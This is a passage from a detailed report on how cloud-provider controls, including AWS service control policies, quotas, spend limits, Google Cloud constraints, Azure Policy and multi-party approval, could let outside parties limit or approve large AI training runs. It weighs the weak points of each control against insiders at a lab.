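Member accounts can't switch off SCPs, but they would no longer be subject to them if they left the organization. AWS describes an SCP that a lab can use to deny the command for leaving. The management account can still remove a member account or move it to an organizational unit where the denial doesn't apply.

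The management account is exempt from SCPs but not from quotas. Its quotas for P and Trn machines also start at zero, and only AWS can raise them. AWS advises customers to use the management account only for administrative tasks that need its special permissions, so a lab that follows this advice has no reason to ask for accelerators there.

SCPs therefore bind almost everyone at a lab who trains models, including researchers, engineers, and the administrators of each team's account, but not the people who can sign in to the management account. They also give little protection against anyone who can instruct those people. If the administrator in the chief technology officer's group runs only a member account, the group can't start accelerators where an SCP forbids them. If he runs the management account, he can change the policy. Having somebody outside the lab hold that account would prevent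 this.

### Policies that AWS manages

In September 2026 AWS introduced a sign-up option under which it manages the customer's SCPs itself. Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that customers open an account with an existing Google, GitHub or Apple login and get $100 of credit. The customer gets a "project", an AWS account with settings for sharing it. Someone who has several projects also has an organization with a management account, as any large AWS customer does. According to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, AWS manages the organization's SCPs and RCPs and the roles through which people get access, and customers who want to write their own policies should sign up the older way.

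AWS publishes the text of these policies, including one that applies to all users in a project and that AWS says the customer cannot change. Its "BlockOrgEscape" statement denies closing the account, leaving the organization, accepting an invitation from another organization, and setting up a separate sign-in system. A second statement, "ProtectManagedRoles", protects AWS's own roles in the account in the way described above for a quota-approver role.

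A different policy lets users change billing and contact details only through a simplified settings page. Another confines most work to the region that AWS has assigned to the project, but exempts Service Quotas so that customers can still request higher quotas.

A management account usually controls both the organization and its SCPs, but under these policies someone at the customer owns the organization while AWS decides what its SCPs contain. The chief technology officer of a company with this kind of account couldn't have "BlockOrgEscape" removed, because none of the company's administrators has the power to do it. The policy has nothing to do with AI, and most of what it forbids is routine administration. But it is an existing SCP that works as a provider-level limit, whereas SCPs are ordinarily administrator-level limits.

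### How a spend limit stops new machines

Customers on a paid plan in this arrangement can set a monthly spend limit for a project, and AWS enforces part of it with SCPs. AWS publishes four policies that it may attach as a project nears its limit. Three block particular services, such as Bedrock. The fourth blocks the creation of almost anything that costs money. It covers the EC2 commands RunInstances and StartInstances, as well as the SageMaker command that starts a training job and the Bedrock command for customizing a model.

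These denials are broader than the sample policy for the training account. They have no condition on instance type, so a project can start neither a small web server nor a machine with eight H100s.

AWS notifies the customer when the project reaches 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, and when it is on course to reach the limit within ten days. About seven days before AWS expects the project to hit the limit, it attaches the SCP, which stops new machines from launching but lets running machines continue. About five days before, AWS pauses idle machines. A P machine counts as idle if its GPUs have done nothing for more than 99% of the past two weeks and it has barely used its memory, processor or network, so a machine in the middle of training would not qualify. About four days before, AWS shuts down the resources that cost the most, which would very likely include any accelerators.

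All these early steps are optional, and the customer chooses them when setting the limit. If the project reaches the limit, AWS pauses it and stops all its resources. AWS keeps the data but permanently deletes it if the customer does nothing for 90 days.

Everyone with access to the project can see the limit, but only the project's owner can manage it. According to AWS, the owner can raise it at any time, which also lifts a block on new machines or reactivates a paused project. The owner can also remove the limit, after which AWS stops monitoring the project's costs. AWS controls only the minimum, which is $20 a month or its cautious estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. An owner with many machines running would have to stop some of them before setting a low limit.

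For large training runs, a limit in dollars would track computing power more closely than AWS's vCPU quotas do. Suppose a machine with eight H100s costs $50 an hour, a round figure. Running 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month would then cost $45 million and, at the 35% utilization used earlier, provide about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a lab switched to B200s, a vCPU quota would let it train about 2.3 times as fast with the same number of machines. Under a limit of $45 million a month, it could afford only half as many B200 machines if they cost twice as much an hour, and would train only about 14% faster. But a monthly limit resets, so a customer could still exceed any total eventually.

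AWS already has spend-limit policies that block new machines and new training jobs, and it attaches them to a customer's account automatically when spending reaches a set limit. AWS built them to protect customers from large bills, and customers request the limit themselves. The policies are good evidence that a provider can block new computing with its existing tools, but weak evidence that it would keep a block in place against a customer's wishes, because a project owner can raise or lift the limit alone.

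### Which customers can have a spend limit

AWS warned in its September 2026 documentation that it was releasing the new arrangement to a limited number of customers. Help Net Security described a gradual rollout to new customers only. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) noted that the warning was still there in early October and hoped that existing accounts would get spend limits soon. At least some customers were using the paid plan by November. A customer with a project in Sydney writes in the *Management & Governance* section of AWS's question-and-answer forum that AWS confirmed the upgrade on November 4. One forum post can't show how far the release has gone, and AWS has not announced that it is complete.

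AWS says spend limits are for experiments, learning and "sandbox workloads", and suit live products only where a brief pause is acceptable. The new sign-up is meant for new users who don't need detailed control over permissions. It doesn't allow an Enterprise Agreement, AWS's contract for large companies, or savings plans, which give discounts for committing to spend. Customers can't choose their region, and AWS tells those with regulated work, such as health records, to sign up the older way. A large AI lab would want several of these things, so one seems very unlikely to use the arrangement for its main training runs.

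Other spending controls announced in 2026 also leave the decision with the customer. Willison points to Google Cloud's Spend Caps, launched in July, which let a customer cap monthly spending on particular services within a project. At its annual conference in December, AWS presented Bedrock Gateway, for companies that use AI models through Bedrock. ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that the customer's own administrators set dollar limits for users and groups, and can block further spending when a limit is reached. CIOL's *AWS Targets Faster Application Launches and Lower AI Costs for Scaling Businesses* (2026) reports that the tool is in restricted preview. It limits what employees spend on running existing models, but does not limit the machines a lab uses to train new ones.

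A startup that outgrows the new arrangement can turn on "advanced features". AWS says this irreversibly gives the customer "complete control" of the organization and its management account. AWS removes any spend limits, and the customer can't create new ones. The customer can also edit the SCPs, which requires root-level permission according to AWS's *Remove organization policies*. AWS is less clear about the policy that contains "BlockOrgEscape". It says this policy stays in place after the change and customers cannot change it, but also that customers can modify the policies AWS used to manage for them. If the second statement covers "BlockOrgEscape" too, AWS keeps no SCP of its own over a customer that has grown large enough to need an Enterprise Agreement.

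## Google Cloud organization policy constraints

Google Cloud's closest equivalent of an SCP is an organization policy. It applies constraints, which limit how a customer may configure the resources it creates, such as instances, disks and training jobs. A lab can use a constraint to keep accelerators in one approved project, much as an SCP can keep them in one AWS account. But projects can override rules set above them, and a constraint applies the same way no matter who makes the request.

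### How a policy passes down

Google Cloud customers arrange their resources in a tree, with the organization at the top. Below it are projects and folders, and folders can hold projects and other folders. Every instance belongs to a project. An administrator can set a policy on the organization, a folder or a project, and everything underneath inherits it by default.

A Google Cloud project's own policy can replace the one it would inherit, whereas an SCP lower in an AWS organization can only add to the restrictions above it. According to Google Cloud, a boolean (on or off) rule set on a project always overrides the same rule on its folder. A list rule, which names values that a project may or may not use, such as regions, also overrides the folder's rule unless the administrator chooses to merge the two. When they are merged, a denial in either rule takes precedence.

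| Type of rule | Folder's policy | Project's policy | What applies in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | On | None | On |
| Boolean | On | Off | Off |
| List | Deny X | Deny Y, merged | Neither X nor Y |
| List | Deny X | Allow X, merged | No X |
| List | Deny X | Allow X, not merged | Only X |

A constraint on accelerators would be boolean, meaning either enforced or not. A lab can therefore forbid accelerators across the organization and then turn the constraint off in its training project. Anyone with permission to set policies could also turn it off in another project, and the organization-level policy would look unchanged. To catch this, the lab's safety staff would have to check the policy in effect in each project. Google Cloud's *Create organization policies* gives a command for this check.

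### Constraints that Google supplies

Google provides many ready-made constraints that customers only need to switch on. Those listed in Google Cloud's *Organization policy constraints* control, for example, whether instances can have public internet addresses and which AI models employees may use through Google's services. None of the listed constraints for Compute Engine, Google Cloud's machine rental service, limits the number or type of GPUs.

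Two of Google's constraints affect where a lab can use accelerators. One sets which projects may create capacity reservations that other projects can share. Google restricts this by default, and a lab could allow it for its training project alone. The other sets which outside organizations a customer may move its projects to, and by default it allows none. On AWS, a lab has to write a service control policy (SCP) to stop member accounts from leaving its organization.

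Google also sets some constraints itself for users of Assured Workloads, a service for customers with strict regulatory requirements, and tells them not to configure or modify these policies. The instruction suggests that a customer's administrators may be able to change them. By contrast, AWS says customers cannot change its "BlockOrgEscape" policy.

### A custom constraint on accelerators

To limit accelerators on its instances, a lab has to write its own constraint in YAML, a text format with less punctuation than JSON. Google Cloud's *Custom constraints* gives an example that restricts a project to one family of ordinary machines. This adaptation blocks instances with accelerators:

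```
name: organizations/123456789/customConstraints/custom.noAccelerators
resourceTypes:
- compute.googleapis.com/Instance
methodTypes:
- CREATE
- UPDATE
condition: |-
  resource.machineType.contains('/machineTypes/a')
  || resource.guestAccelerators.exists(g, g.acceleratorCount > 0)
actionType: DENY
displayName: No accelerators outside the training project
description: Ask the safety team to approve your run.
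```

The name contains the organization's number and a label that the lab chooses. The resource type limits the rule to instances.

The condition has two tests, and an instance that meets either one breaks the rule. The first matches machine types that begin with "a", which are Google's families for heavy AI work. One of them, a3-highgpu-8g, has eight H100s. The second matches instances with attached GPUs, because customers can add some older GPU models to an ordinary machine. As on AWS, a stricter lab could also list the G families.

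The action type is DENY, so Google Cloud refuses any request that meets the condition. The alternative, ALLOW, permits only requests that meet the condition, so a mistake in an ALLOW rule can block far more than the lab intended.

The method types are the operations that Google Cloud checks. If the constraint covered only CREATE, an engineer might be able to create an ordinary instance and attach GPUs to it later, so the sample also covers UPDATE. With UPDATE covered, Google Cloud also blocks any change to an instance that already breaks the rule, unless the change fixes the problem.

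The last two lines appear in the error message, so the lab can tell a refused engineer whom to ask.

Uploading this file only defines the constraint. To enforce it, the lab needs a policy:

```
name: organizations/123456789/policies/custom.noAccelerators
spec:
  rules:
  - enforce: true
```

A second policy exempts the training project. It is the same except that its name begins with the project instead of the organization, and its last line is "enforce: false". A lab with several training projects could instead exempt every project with a certain tag, but then anyone who can attach the tag can exempt a project.

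Google Cloud lets an administrator test a policy with a dry run before enforcing it. The administrator puts the rules under "dryRunSpec" instead of "spec", and Google Cloud allows the requests that break them but records each one. The lab can check the record for legitimate work the rules would have blocked, then set the live policy.

A live policy can take up to 15 minutes to take full effect, which hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks. A bigger limitation is that policies are not retroactive, as Google Cloud's *Create custom organization policy constraints* explains, so a secret run that began before the lab adopted the rule would continue on the machines already running. An engineer could probably also restart a stopped instance that already had accelerators, whereas the sample SCP blocks restarts.

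### Managed training jobs

The constraint on instances does not cover Google Cloud's managed training service, its counterpart to SageMaker, because a training job is a different type of resource. A lab can write a similar constraint for jobs by changing the resource type to aiplatform.googleapis.com/CustomJob and using this condition:

```
resource.jobSpec.workerPoolSpecs.exists(spec,
  spec.machineSpec.acceleratorCount > 0)
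```

A worker pool is a group of identical machines that work on the job, and the condition checks each pool for accelerators. A thorough lab would also cover Google Cloud's two other types of training job, which search automatically for good training settings or model designs.

A request for a managed job describes the whole job, so a constraint can limit the job's size. Google Cloud lets customers write constraints on the number of machines in each pool, the number of accelerators in each machine and the job's time limit, among other things. Suppose a lab allows each job one pool of at most 100 machines with eight H100s each, for at most seven days. At the 35% utilization used earlier, one job could perform about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The chief technology officer's group planned a run of 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would need about 220 of these jobs in a row and take more than four years. Running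 jobs side by side would help only if the group could connect them into a single run.

This is the closest a constraint comes to limiting training compute. It would work only if the group could not rent ordinary instances instead, which large labs often prefer because they can control the whole system.

### TPUs

Whether a lab can constrain TPUs depends on how its engineers request them. For a managed training job, the lab can set a constraint on the TPU topology, the number and arrangement of connected chips. Engineers can also get TPUs through Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs customers' software on groups of machines called node pools. Google Cloud's *Services that support custom constraints* lists node pools, so a lab can probably restrict TPUs there by machine type.

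Engineers can also request TPUs through the Cloud TPU API, which is separate from Compute Engine. Google Cloud's *Manage queued resources* describes how customers use the API to join a queue for chips. In March 2026 the list of services that support custom constraints did not include this API. An engineer who could not start H100s in a project might therefore still get TPUs there, with the right permission and quota.

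The lab has other ways to close this gap. Google Cloud's *Available constraints* describes a built-in constraint that sets which services a project may use. If it covers Cloud TPU, the lab could block that service in every project except the training project. The lab could also request TPU quotas only for the training project, or give only the training team permission to create TPU machines.

### Rules about actions and rules about configuration

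An SCP limits the actions that people and programs can take, while a constraint limits the configuration of what they create. The instance fields that a constraint can test don't identify who requested the instance, so the same rule applies to everyone. Google Cloud has no exempt account like AWS's management account. To restrict particular people, a lab on Google Cloud uses permissions instead.

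The difference is less sharp because an AWS SCP can test some properties of a request, such as the instance type in the sample SCP. The table shows which rules a lab could write with each.

| Rule | SCP | Custom constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only in the training account or project | Yes | Yes |
| Only the training team may start accelerators | Yes | No |
| At most four GPUs in any instance | Yes, by naming instance types | Yes |
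| At most 600 accelerator instances in total | No | No |
| No quota request above 4,800 H100s | No | Only for some requests |

The limit on total instances matters most for a large run, but neither system can impose it. Google Cloud checks each instance separately, without counting the lab's others, so a rule that allows one instance with eight H100s also allows 1,250 of them. Customers can also manage instances in groups, but a constraint can test only a group's name, description and network ports, not its size.

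A quota does limit the total, and Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies* describes constraints on quota requests. Suppose the lab has 600 instances with eight H100s each, which fill its quota of 4,800 H100s. If the chief technology officer's group needs 900 more instances, it would have to request a quota of 12,000. A constraint could deny any request above 4,800, so the group's request would fail before it reached Google's reviewers.

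However, constraints on quota requests cover only requests made through the Cloud Quotas API, which Google's command-line tool also uses. They do not apply to requests made in Google Cloud's web console or through the Service Usage API. For the Service Usage API, Google Cloud recommends a deny policy, which blocks the people it names from using a permission even if they have been granted it elsewhere. Google Cloud suggests no fix for the console, although the same deny policy might work there. Constraints on quota requests were also still in preview in March 2026, so Google had not yet fully released them.

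Google Cloud's example of a quota cap also seems flawed. It uses ALLOW for requests that concern a particular quota and stay below a maximum. Google defines ALLOW as blocking everything else, so the example would also block requests for every other quota. A rule that denies only larger values of that quota would be safer.

A lab would therefore combine the two controls to limit a large run. A constraint can keep accelerators in the training project, and that project's quota then caps how many the company can run. Because Google counts GPUs by model, the cap would be tighter than on AWS. Neither control would help if the group took over instances already running in the training project.

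A lab could also require every new accelerator instance to have a label with the number of an approved run. One of Google's example constraints works this way, refusing any instance without a "cost_center" label, which companies use for billing. The engineer who creates the instance writes the label, so the group could copy a number from a legitimate run. That would leave a false record, which safety staff might notice if they compared the labels with their own list of approvals.

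### Who can edit the policies

Setting a policy requires the Organization Policy Administrator role. At most companies, a small central team that runs the cloud platform or its security holds this role, and project owners do not get it automatically.

The lab can give people the role for part of its resource hierarchy. Google Cloud shows how to limit the role to resources with a certain tag, such as development environments, and says in its Kubernetes documentation that customers can also grant it on a folder or a project. This is convenient for a large company, but it weakens a rule about accelerators. Since a boolean rule on a project overrides the one above it, someone who holds the role for a single project can switch the rule off there.

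People who don't currently hold the role may still be able to get it and lift the rule. An Organization Administrator, who controls permissions for the whole organization, can take the role or give it to someone else. Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies for allow policies* describes constraints on who can receive which roles, and a lab could use one to stop new people from getting this role. But anyone who already has the role could turn off that constraint too.

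If the administrator in the chief technology officer's group holds the role, he can exempt a project the group chooses with one command, and the exemption takes full effect within 15 minutes. Google Cloud records the change in an audit log that customers cannot turn off, but somebody at the lab has to read the log to notice it. The group would also need a GPU quota in that project, and would have to ask Google for one if the lab had never requested it there.

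### Azure Policy

Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI has used for years, has a similar system called Azure Policy. Customers sort their subscriptions into management groups, which work like Google Cloud's folders, and a policy on a group applies to every subscription below it. Like a Google constraint, an Azure policy checks how a resource is configured. Microsoft supplies one that restricts a subscription to a list of machine sizes, so a lab could leave accelerator machines off the list everywhere except in its training subscription. Policies from different levels all apply, as with SCPs, so a subscription can't override a denial by adopting a looser policy, although someone with enough permission at the higher level can grant an exemption. Azure reports existing machines that break a new policy but leaves them running. It checks machines one at a time, so limiting the total still depends on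 the vCPU quotas that Microsoft sets for each subscription.

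## Who can lift each limit

Each limit described so far has someone who can loosen it, usually a person who works for the lab. The table lists who that is, whether a second person has to agree, and what record the change leaves.

| Limit | Who can loosen it | Must a second person agree? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service quota | An engineer or administrator with the right permission files a request, and the provider's software or staff grant it | Nobody else at the lab, only the provider | Log entries for the request and the new value |
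| SCP | An organization administrator in the management account, or a delegated administrator | No | Log entry |
| AWS-managed SCP | The organization's owner, by turning on advanced features, or a project's owner for spend limits | No | None that AWS describes, though the team sees a different console |
| Google Cloud constraint | Anyone with the Organization Policy Administrator role for the organization or for the project concerned | No | Audit log that the customer can't turn off |
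| Capacity reservation | An engineer with the right permission, within the quota | Nobody else at the lab, and the provider checks only supply | Log entry and a larger bill |

Account administrators decide which engineers may request quota or reserve machines, but they can't change an SCP set above their account.

Quota requests leave a detailed record. AWS publishes two sample CloudTrail entries for an account that asked to double a small quota from 5 to 10. The first lists the user's name, the network address that sent the request, the time and the requested value. AWS approved the increase two minutes later. The second entry lists the new quota but doesn't name anyone at AWS, so a lab couldn't tell from it whether a person or a program approved the request. CloudTrail shows only recent events unless the customer sets up a trail, which copies the entries to storage.

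According to Google Cloud, its Owner and Editor roles include permission to change quotas by default. A company that gives its engineers the Editor role therefore lets them request more GPUs, perhaps without having thought about it.

AWS-managed SCPs look harder to loosen because customers can't edit most of them. Under the paid plan of AWS's new sign-up, one of these SCPs blocks buying Capacity Blocks, creating capacity reservations and using Spot Instances, and AWS says customers can't modify it. But AWS also tells customers who want more services to turn on advanced features, which the owner does by picking a team name, verifying an email address and confirming. AWS recommends telling the team first, but doesn't describe any review or second person's approval.

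SCPs and constraints therefore restrict nearly everyone at a lab except its top administrators, the people the chief technology officer would most want in his group. Quotas restrict the administrators too, because only the provider can raise them, but the provider will do so on a routine request from one authorized person. Suppose the administrator in the group runs the management account. Without anyone else at the lab agreeing, he can detach the SCP that keeps accelerators out of the group's account, a change that AWS says takes effect immediately, and then ask AWS for 900 more instances.

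AWS reviews the lab's quota request, which makes it a second party to the decision. It is a weak one by the standard of the two-person rule, because nobody has told the AWS reviewer whose consent the lab's own rules require.

A lab could get a stronger second party by handing one of its own controls to an outsider. Cloud providers already support some arrangements of this kind, although they built them for billing and data protection.

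### A partner that holds the management account

AWS sells some of its services through resellers, which it calls partners. The partner pays AWS and then bills the customer. AWS's reseller program has two account models, which differ in who owns the customer's accounts. The owner is whoever accepted AWS's customer agreement and controls the root user's email address. The customer owns the accounts in the End-Customer Account Model, and the partner owns them in the Solution Provider Account Model.

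*AWS Account Resale Models*, a guide from the reseller SoftwareOne, states that the partner must own the payer account (another name for the management account) in both versions. AWS's separate program for distributors similarly requires a customer that joins to move its account under a management account that the distributor specifies.

An outside company then controls the one account that SCPs don't restrict. SoftwareOne says it can use "guardrails" to restrict features in its customers' accounts, such as access to invoices. A partner could likewise attach the sample policy that denies P and Trn machines, then lift it for the training account once satisfied that the lab had agreed to a run. It could also deny quota requests from the lab's accounts. Unlike most of the options here, a partner-held management account can therefore be used to control whether the lab can start machines.

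The denial is a crude limit. Once the partner lifts it, the training account can start as many machines as its quota allows, and the group could still take over machines that are already running.

The arrangement also fails if the lab keeps a way into the management account. TD SYNNEX (2025), a large distributor, stores root passwords in an encrypted vault, limits access to designated administrators and their direct supervisors, and uses the root user only for tasks that require it. But it also gives customers a user in the management account so they can control their organizations. If that user can edit SCPs, the lab's chief technology officer can lift the limits with just that user's password, which makes the SCPs administrator-level limits again.

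AWS re:Post's *Best practices for distributors in delegating and restricting access privileges* describes how a distributor and its customer can share control of the root user. The distributor controls the email address, the customer keeps the device that generates login codes, and neither can sign in without the other. This arrangement protects little on its own because few tasks require the root user. An ordinary administrator of the management account can detach an SCP, so the lab would also have to give up every other login that can change policies in that account.

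Buying AWS through a reseller no longer automatically puts the management account outside the customer's control. Since November 2025, AWS has offered resellers Billing Transfer, which lets them take over the bills while customers "retain full control of their management accounts" (AWS 2025). A lab that wanted an outside party to hold the account would have to choose the older arrangement, in which the reseller holds it, and specify in its contract when the reseller may change a service control policy (SCP).

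Even then, the lab could open a new account directly with AWS, outside the partner's organization. That account's quota for P machines would start at zero, so the group would again have to persuade AWS to raise it. If AWS knew about the partner's role, it would have good reason to contact the partner about a request for thousands of H100s from a new account in the same company's name.

### Approval features that need several people

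AWS lets customers require several people to approve certain operations. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* explains that the customer names a team of approvers. When someone attempts one of these operations, AWS holds it as pending while the approvers vote on a separate website, and carries it out only if enough of them approve.

AWS's multi-party approval covers only a few operations. In AWS Backup, it covers giving and revoking access to a specially protected set of backups, called a logically air-gapped vault, and attaching or removing the approval team. In AWS Payment Cryptography, which manages keys for card payments, it covers importing the certificate on which later keys depend, and attaching or removing the team. It doesn't cover starting a machine, raising a quota or detaching an SCP, and customers can't add those actions themselves, since AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party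 approval* defines the protected operations as a predefined list.

The feature is still a useful model because removing the approval team also requires approval. SCPs lack this protection, so one administrator can turn them off for the whole organization.

Approvers sign in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for employee logins, which the customer's own administrators run. Until February 2026, an administrator could reset an approver's password and vote in the approver's place. Each vote now also requires a six-digit code that AWS emails to the approver, who has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it, according to AWS (2026). An administrator who also runs the lab's email might still be able to read the code, so an approver whose mailbox is at another company would be harder to impersonate.

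AWS extended multi-party approval to Payment Cryptography in May 2026. AWS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent anyone from changing the certificates alone, which is close to what an approver of training runs would want. AWS could add other operations in the same way. RunInstances would be a poor choice, because programs call it all day to replace failed machines and meet demand, and AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that must happen immediately. Raising an accelerator quota or detaching an SCP happens far less often and can usually wait a day.

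Microsoft's equivalent, multi-user authorization, comes closer to an outside approver. It depends on a Resource Guard, an Azure object that someone other than the backup administrator must own. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes how the administrator gets permission for a dangerous operation on a backup vault, such as turning off its protection against deletion. The administrator asks the guard's owner, who grants a temporary role on the guard. Azure refuses the operation if the administrator lacks that role. After the operation, the owner removes the role or uses a tool that makes it expire.

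The guard can be in a different tenant from the vault. A tenant is an organization's directory of users and permissions, so administrators of one have no automatic power in another. Microsoft rates isolation as maximum in this setup, medium when the guard is in a separate subscription of the same tenant, and lowest when it is in the same subscription. If an auditor owned the guard's tenant, the lab's chief technology officer couldn't order anyone there to approve, and the lab's administrators couldn't grant themselves the role.

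The guarded operations all concern backups, though. Guarding is mandatory for two of them, disabling the vault's security features and removing the guard itself. It is optional for the others, which include deleting backups and keeping them for a shorter time. Microsoft says that operations on the original machines are beyond the guard's scope, so it can't stop anyone from starting or deleting a machine. Microsoft would have to change the guard to cover increases in Azure's vCPU quotas, but the hard part, a guard that another organization holds, already exists.

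If someone forgets to withdraw an approval, a role granted for one backup operation could cover the next one, and a permission granted for one ninety-day training run could cover a second run that nobody had discussed. An expiry date would prevent most of this.

### Locks that nobody can lift early

Storage services have stricter limits than any of these. S3, AWS's main storage service, has a feature called Object Lock that lets a customer set a date before which nobody can delete or overwrite a file. In its strict setting, called compliance mode, even the account's root user can't shorten the period, although the customer can extend it. The only way to delete the file sooner is to close the account. Google Cloud similarly lets a customer lock the retention period on a storage bucket, which is a container for files, and nobody can shorten the period after that. Financial firms use such locks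 to comply with record-keeping rules.

These locks don't stop anyone from starting machines, but they can protect the logs. A lab can set up a trail that sends CloudTrail's entries to a locked bucket. The administrator in the group then can't delete the record of his quota request, even with the root password. He could stop the trail, but CloudTrail would log that command too. If the copies go to an account that an auditor owns, he also can't remove them by closing an account. This comes close to the tamper-proof logs that Banerjee and Aarne want.

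AWS could build a similar lock for SCPs, letting a lab attach a policy that nobody could detach for a year. AWS's guide to SCPs and Google Cloud's guide to constraints describe no such setting. The closest thing for machines is the commitment in a future-dated capacity reservation, but it sets the minimum number of machines a customer must keep and doesn't limit how many it may start.

A locked policy would need no outside holder, which is attractive for a lab that doesn't trust any, but it would also lock in mistakes. If an administrator locked the sample accelerator policy with a typo in the training account's number, the lab couldn't start a P machine there until the lock expired. AWS could reduce that risk with a trial period of a few days before the lock became final.

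### When the outside holder doesn't answer

An outside holder may be asleep, on strike, bankrupt or cut off by a network failure when the lab needs a change. The harm depends on the limit. SCPs and quotas apply when someone requests a machine, so a run that has already started continues. But if the holder restores the denial after launch, the run could be unable to replace broken machines, so the denial should stay off for the training account until the run ends. Products are more exposed because a lab that sells access to its models starts more machines as demand rises. An SCP that confined all accelerators to the training account would prevent the lab from adding those machines until the holder changed it.

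Having several approvers helps. Suppose each approver can be reached in time nine times out of ten and would wrongly approve an improper run one time in ten, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that a legitimate run has to wait and, if every approver answers, the chance that an improper run gets through.

| Approvals needed | Legitimate run has to wait | Improper run gets through |
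|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Requiring both of two approvers lets through almost as few improper runs as requiring three of five, but it causes the most delays. Requiring two of three lets through fewer improper runs than a single approver does and causes fewer delays. But if only one of the three works outside the lab, the two insiders can approve a run without the outsider, and both may report to the chief technology officer. If the lab instead gave two of the three places to outsiders, any two approvals would include at least one outsider. The outsiders could then approve a run by themselves, but that wouldn't matter much because the lab would still have to start it.

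An insider could also attack the approval team by making its members unavailable. AWS counts an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response, or if the approver's login no longer works, for example because an administrator deleted it. If a team needs approval from two of its three members, an administrator who disabled two logins would block every approval. This would inconvenience the company but wouldn't help the administrator start a run, so the control would fail safely.

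Companies usually deal with such cases through emergency or "break-glass" access, a powerful login that nobody uses in ordinary work and that sets off an alarm when used. TD SYNNEX's rule that direct supervisors can also reach root passwords serves this purpose. Emergency access is a weak point in any approval scheme, since the group inside the lab could declare an emergency and use it.

AWS Backup has a better design for this because its emergency route needs several people, just as its ordinary one does. According to AWS, an approval team can open a customer's backups even when an accident or attack has made the account that created them inaccessible. The customer sets up a separate recovery account, and the team votes to connect the backups to it.

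A lab could copy this by requiring two people, at least one of them from outside, to use the emergency login to the management account. It could also keep little unused quota, so that someone who faked an emergency would gain few accelerators. Removing an SCP doesn't raise any quota, so the lab could still run machines only up to its existing quotas. The gain would be larger if the lab had followed AWS's advice to ask for a margin of 10% to 30%, and much larger if it had large unused quotas in other accounts.

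### When the outside holder makes a mistake

An outside holder can also do damage by accident. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted a private cloud (servers set aside for one customer) belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Members could not see their accounts online for about a week.

Google later explained that its staff had used an internal tool to set up the private cloud a year earlier, because the fund's machines needed special placement, and had left one field blank. The system defaulted to a one-year term and deleted everything when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system sent notices only for deletions that a customer had requested. The private cloud ran across two zones to guard against failures, but the deletion covered both. The fund recovered from backups, including some it kept with another company.

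The cause matters for an approval scheme because Google's staff had handled one customer through a tool outside the normal process. An approval service for AI labs would have very few customers, all of them large, so a provider would probably also run it at first with internal tools and manual steps. A field left blank in such a tool could cause a legitimate run to be refused, or shut down two months in. Google says it has since retired the tool and let customers control this kind of setup themselves. An approval scheme couldn't use that fix, because the customer must not control the approval.

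A provider that wrongly refuses a quota increase delays the lab, but the lab's existing machines keep running. A partner with the management account could do far more damage by attaching an SCP that denies everything. The SCP would bind even the root users of the lab's accounts, and the lab would have to wait for the partner to detach it. The partner could also close the member accounts. A thief who got into the partner's systems would have the same powers, possibly over many customers at once.

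A lab could give the outside company less power by keeping the management account and delegating only the editing of SCPs to an account the outsider runs. The outsider then couldn't close any accounts. But because the lab would still hold the management account, its chief technology officer could have the delegation withdrawn on the morning of the run.

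## How a cloud provider could approve a training run

The lab's chief technology officer can withdraw any power that the lab has delegated, so an approval procedure that he can't cancel has to use a limit that the provider controls. The provider also has to ask for evidence that the right people at the lab have agreed to the run.

### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments regulate AI labs partly through the companies that rent them computers. Governments already use airlines and banks this way. Airlines keep records on passengers, check their identities and stop some from boarding, and banks do similar work to prevent money laundering.

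The proposal gives cloud providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects a lab's models, algorithms and training data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores basic information about who used which machines and for how long. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether they use the machines as declared. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off access for customers who break the rules.

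| Role | Before a run | During or after a run |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, machines and networks | Continues the same protection |
| Record keeper | Records the customer's identity | Records machine use, which investigators can consult after an incident |
| Verifier | Checks identity, and may ask for proof that the developer has notified the government | Compares the use of the machines with the declaration |
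| Enforcer | Withholds machines until the developer shows it has taken the required steps | Slows or stops the work, or closes the account |

A provider comes closest to approving a run in advance when it withholds machines until the developer supplies proof. Heim and colleagues suggest asking for proof that the developer has told the government about a run above a compute threshold. A stricter law could require proof of government approval. The right-hand column lists checks, which can still limit harm because a provider that notices a problem in the second week can stop a run planned for ninety days.

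Under this scheme, the government gives consent and the developer passes proof of it to the provider. The chief technology officer could notify the government himself, describe the run as the company's next model, and give the provider the receipt. This would meet the provider's requirements without the board knowing about the run. The scheme guards against a lab that hides a run from the state, but to protect a lab from its own executives, the provider would need to check who inside the company has consented.

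Heim and colleagues point out that providers can put conditions on AI development into their terms of service without waiting for a law. This part of the proposal would be easy to adapt. A lab's board could ask for such a condition in the lab's own contract, and the provider would then check signatures at its customer's request.

### Proposals since 2024

An executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 had told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, each report under the department's proposed rule would have included the expected computing power, the start and completion dates, and information about the model. A lab would have to declare much the same things to get a provider's approval for a training run, although the proposed rule covered only foreign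 customers and required reporting rather than permission.

Cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers in June 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power concerns Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

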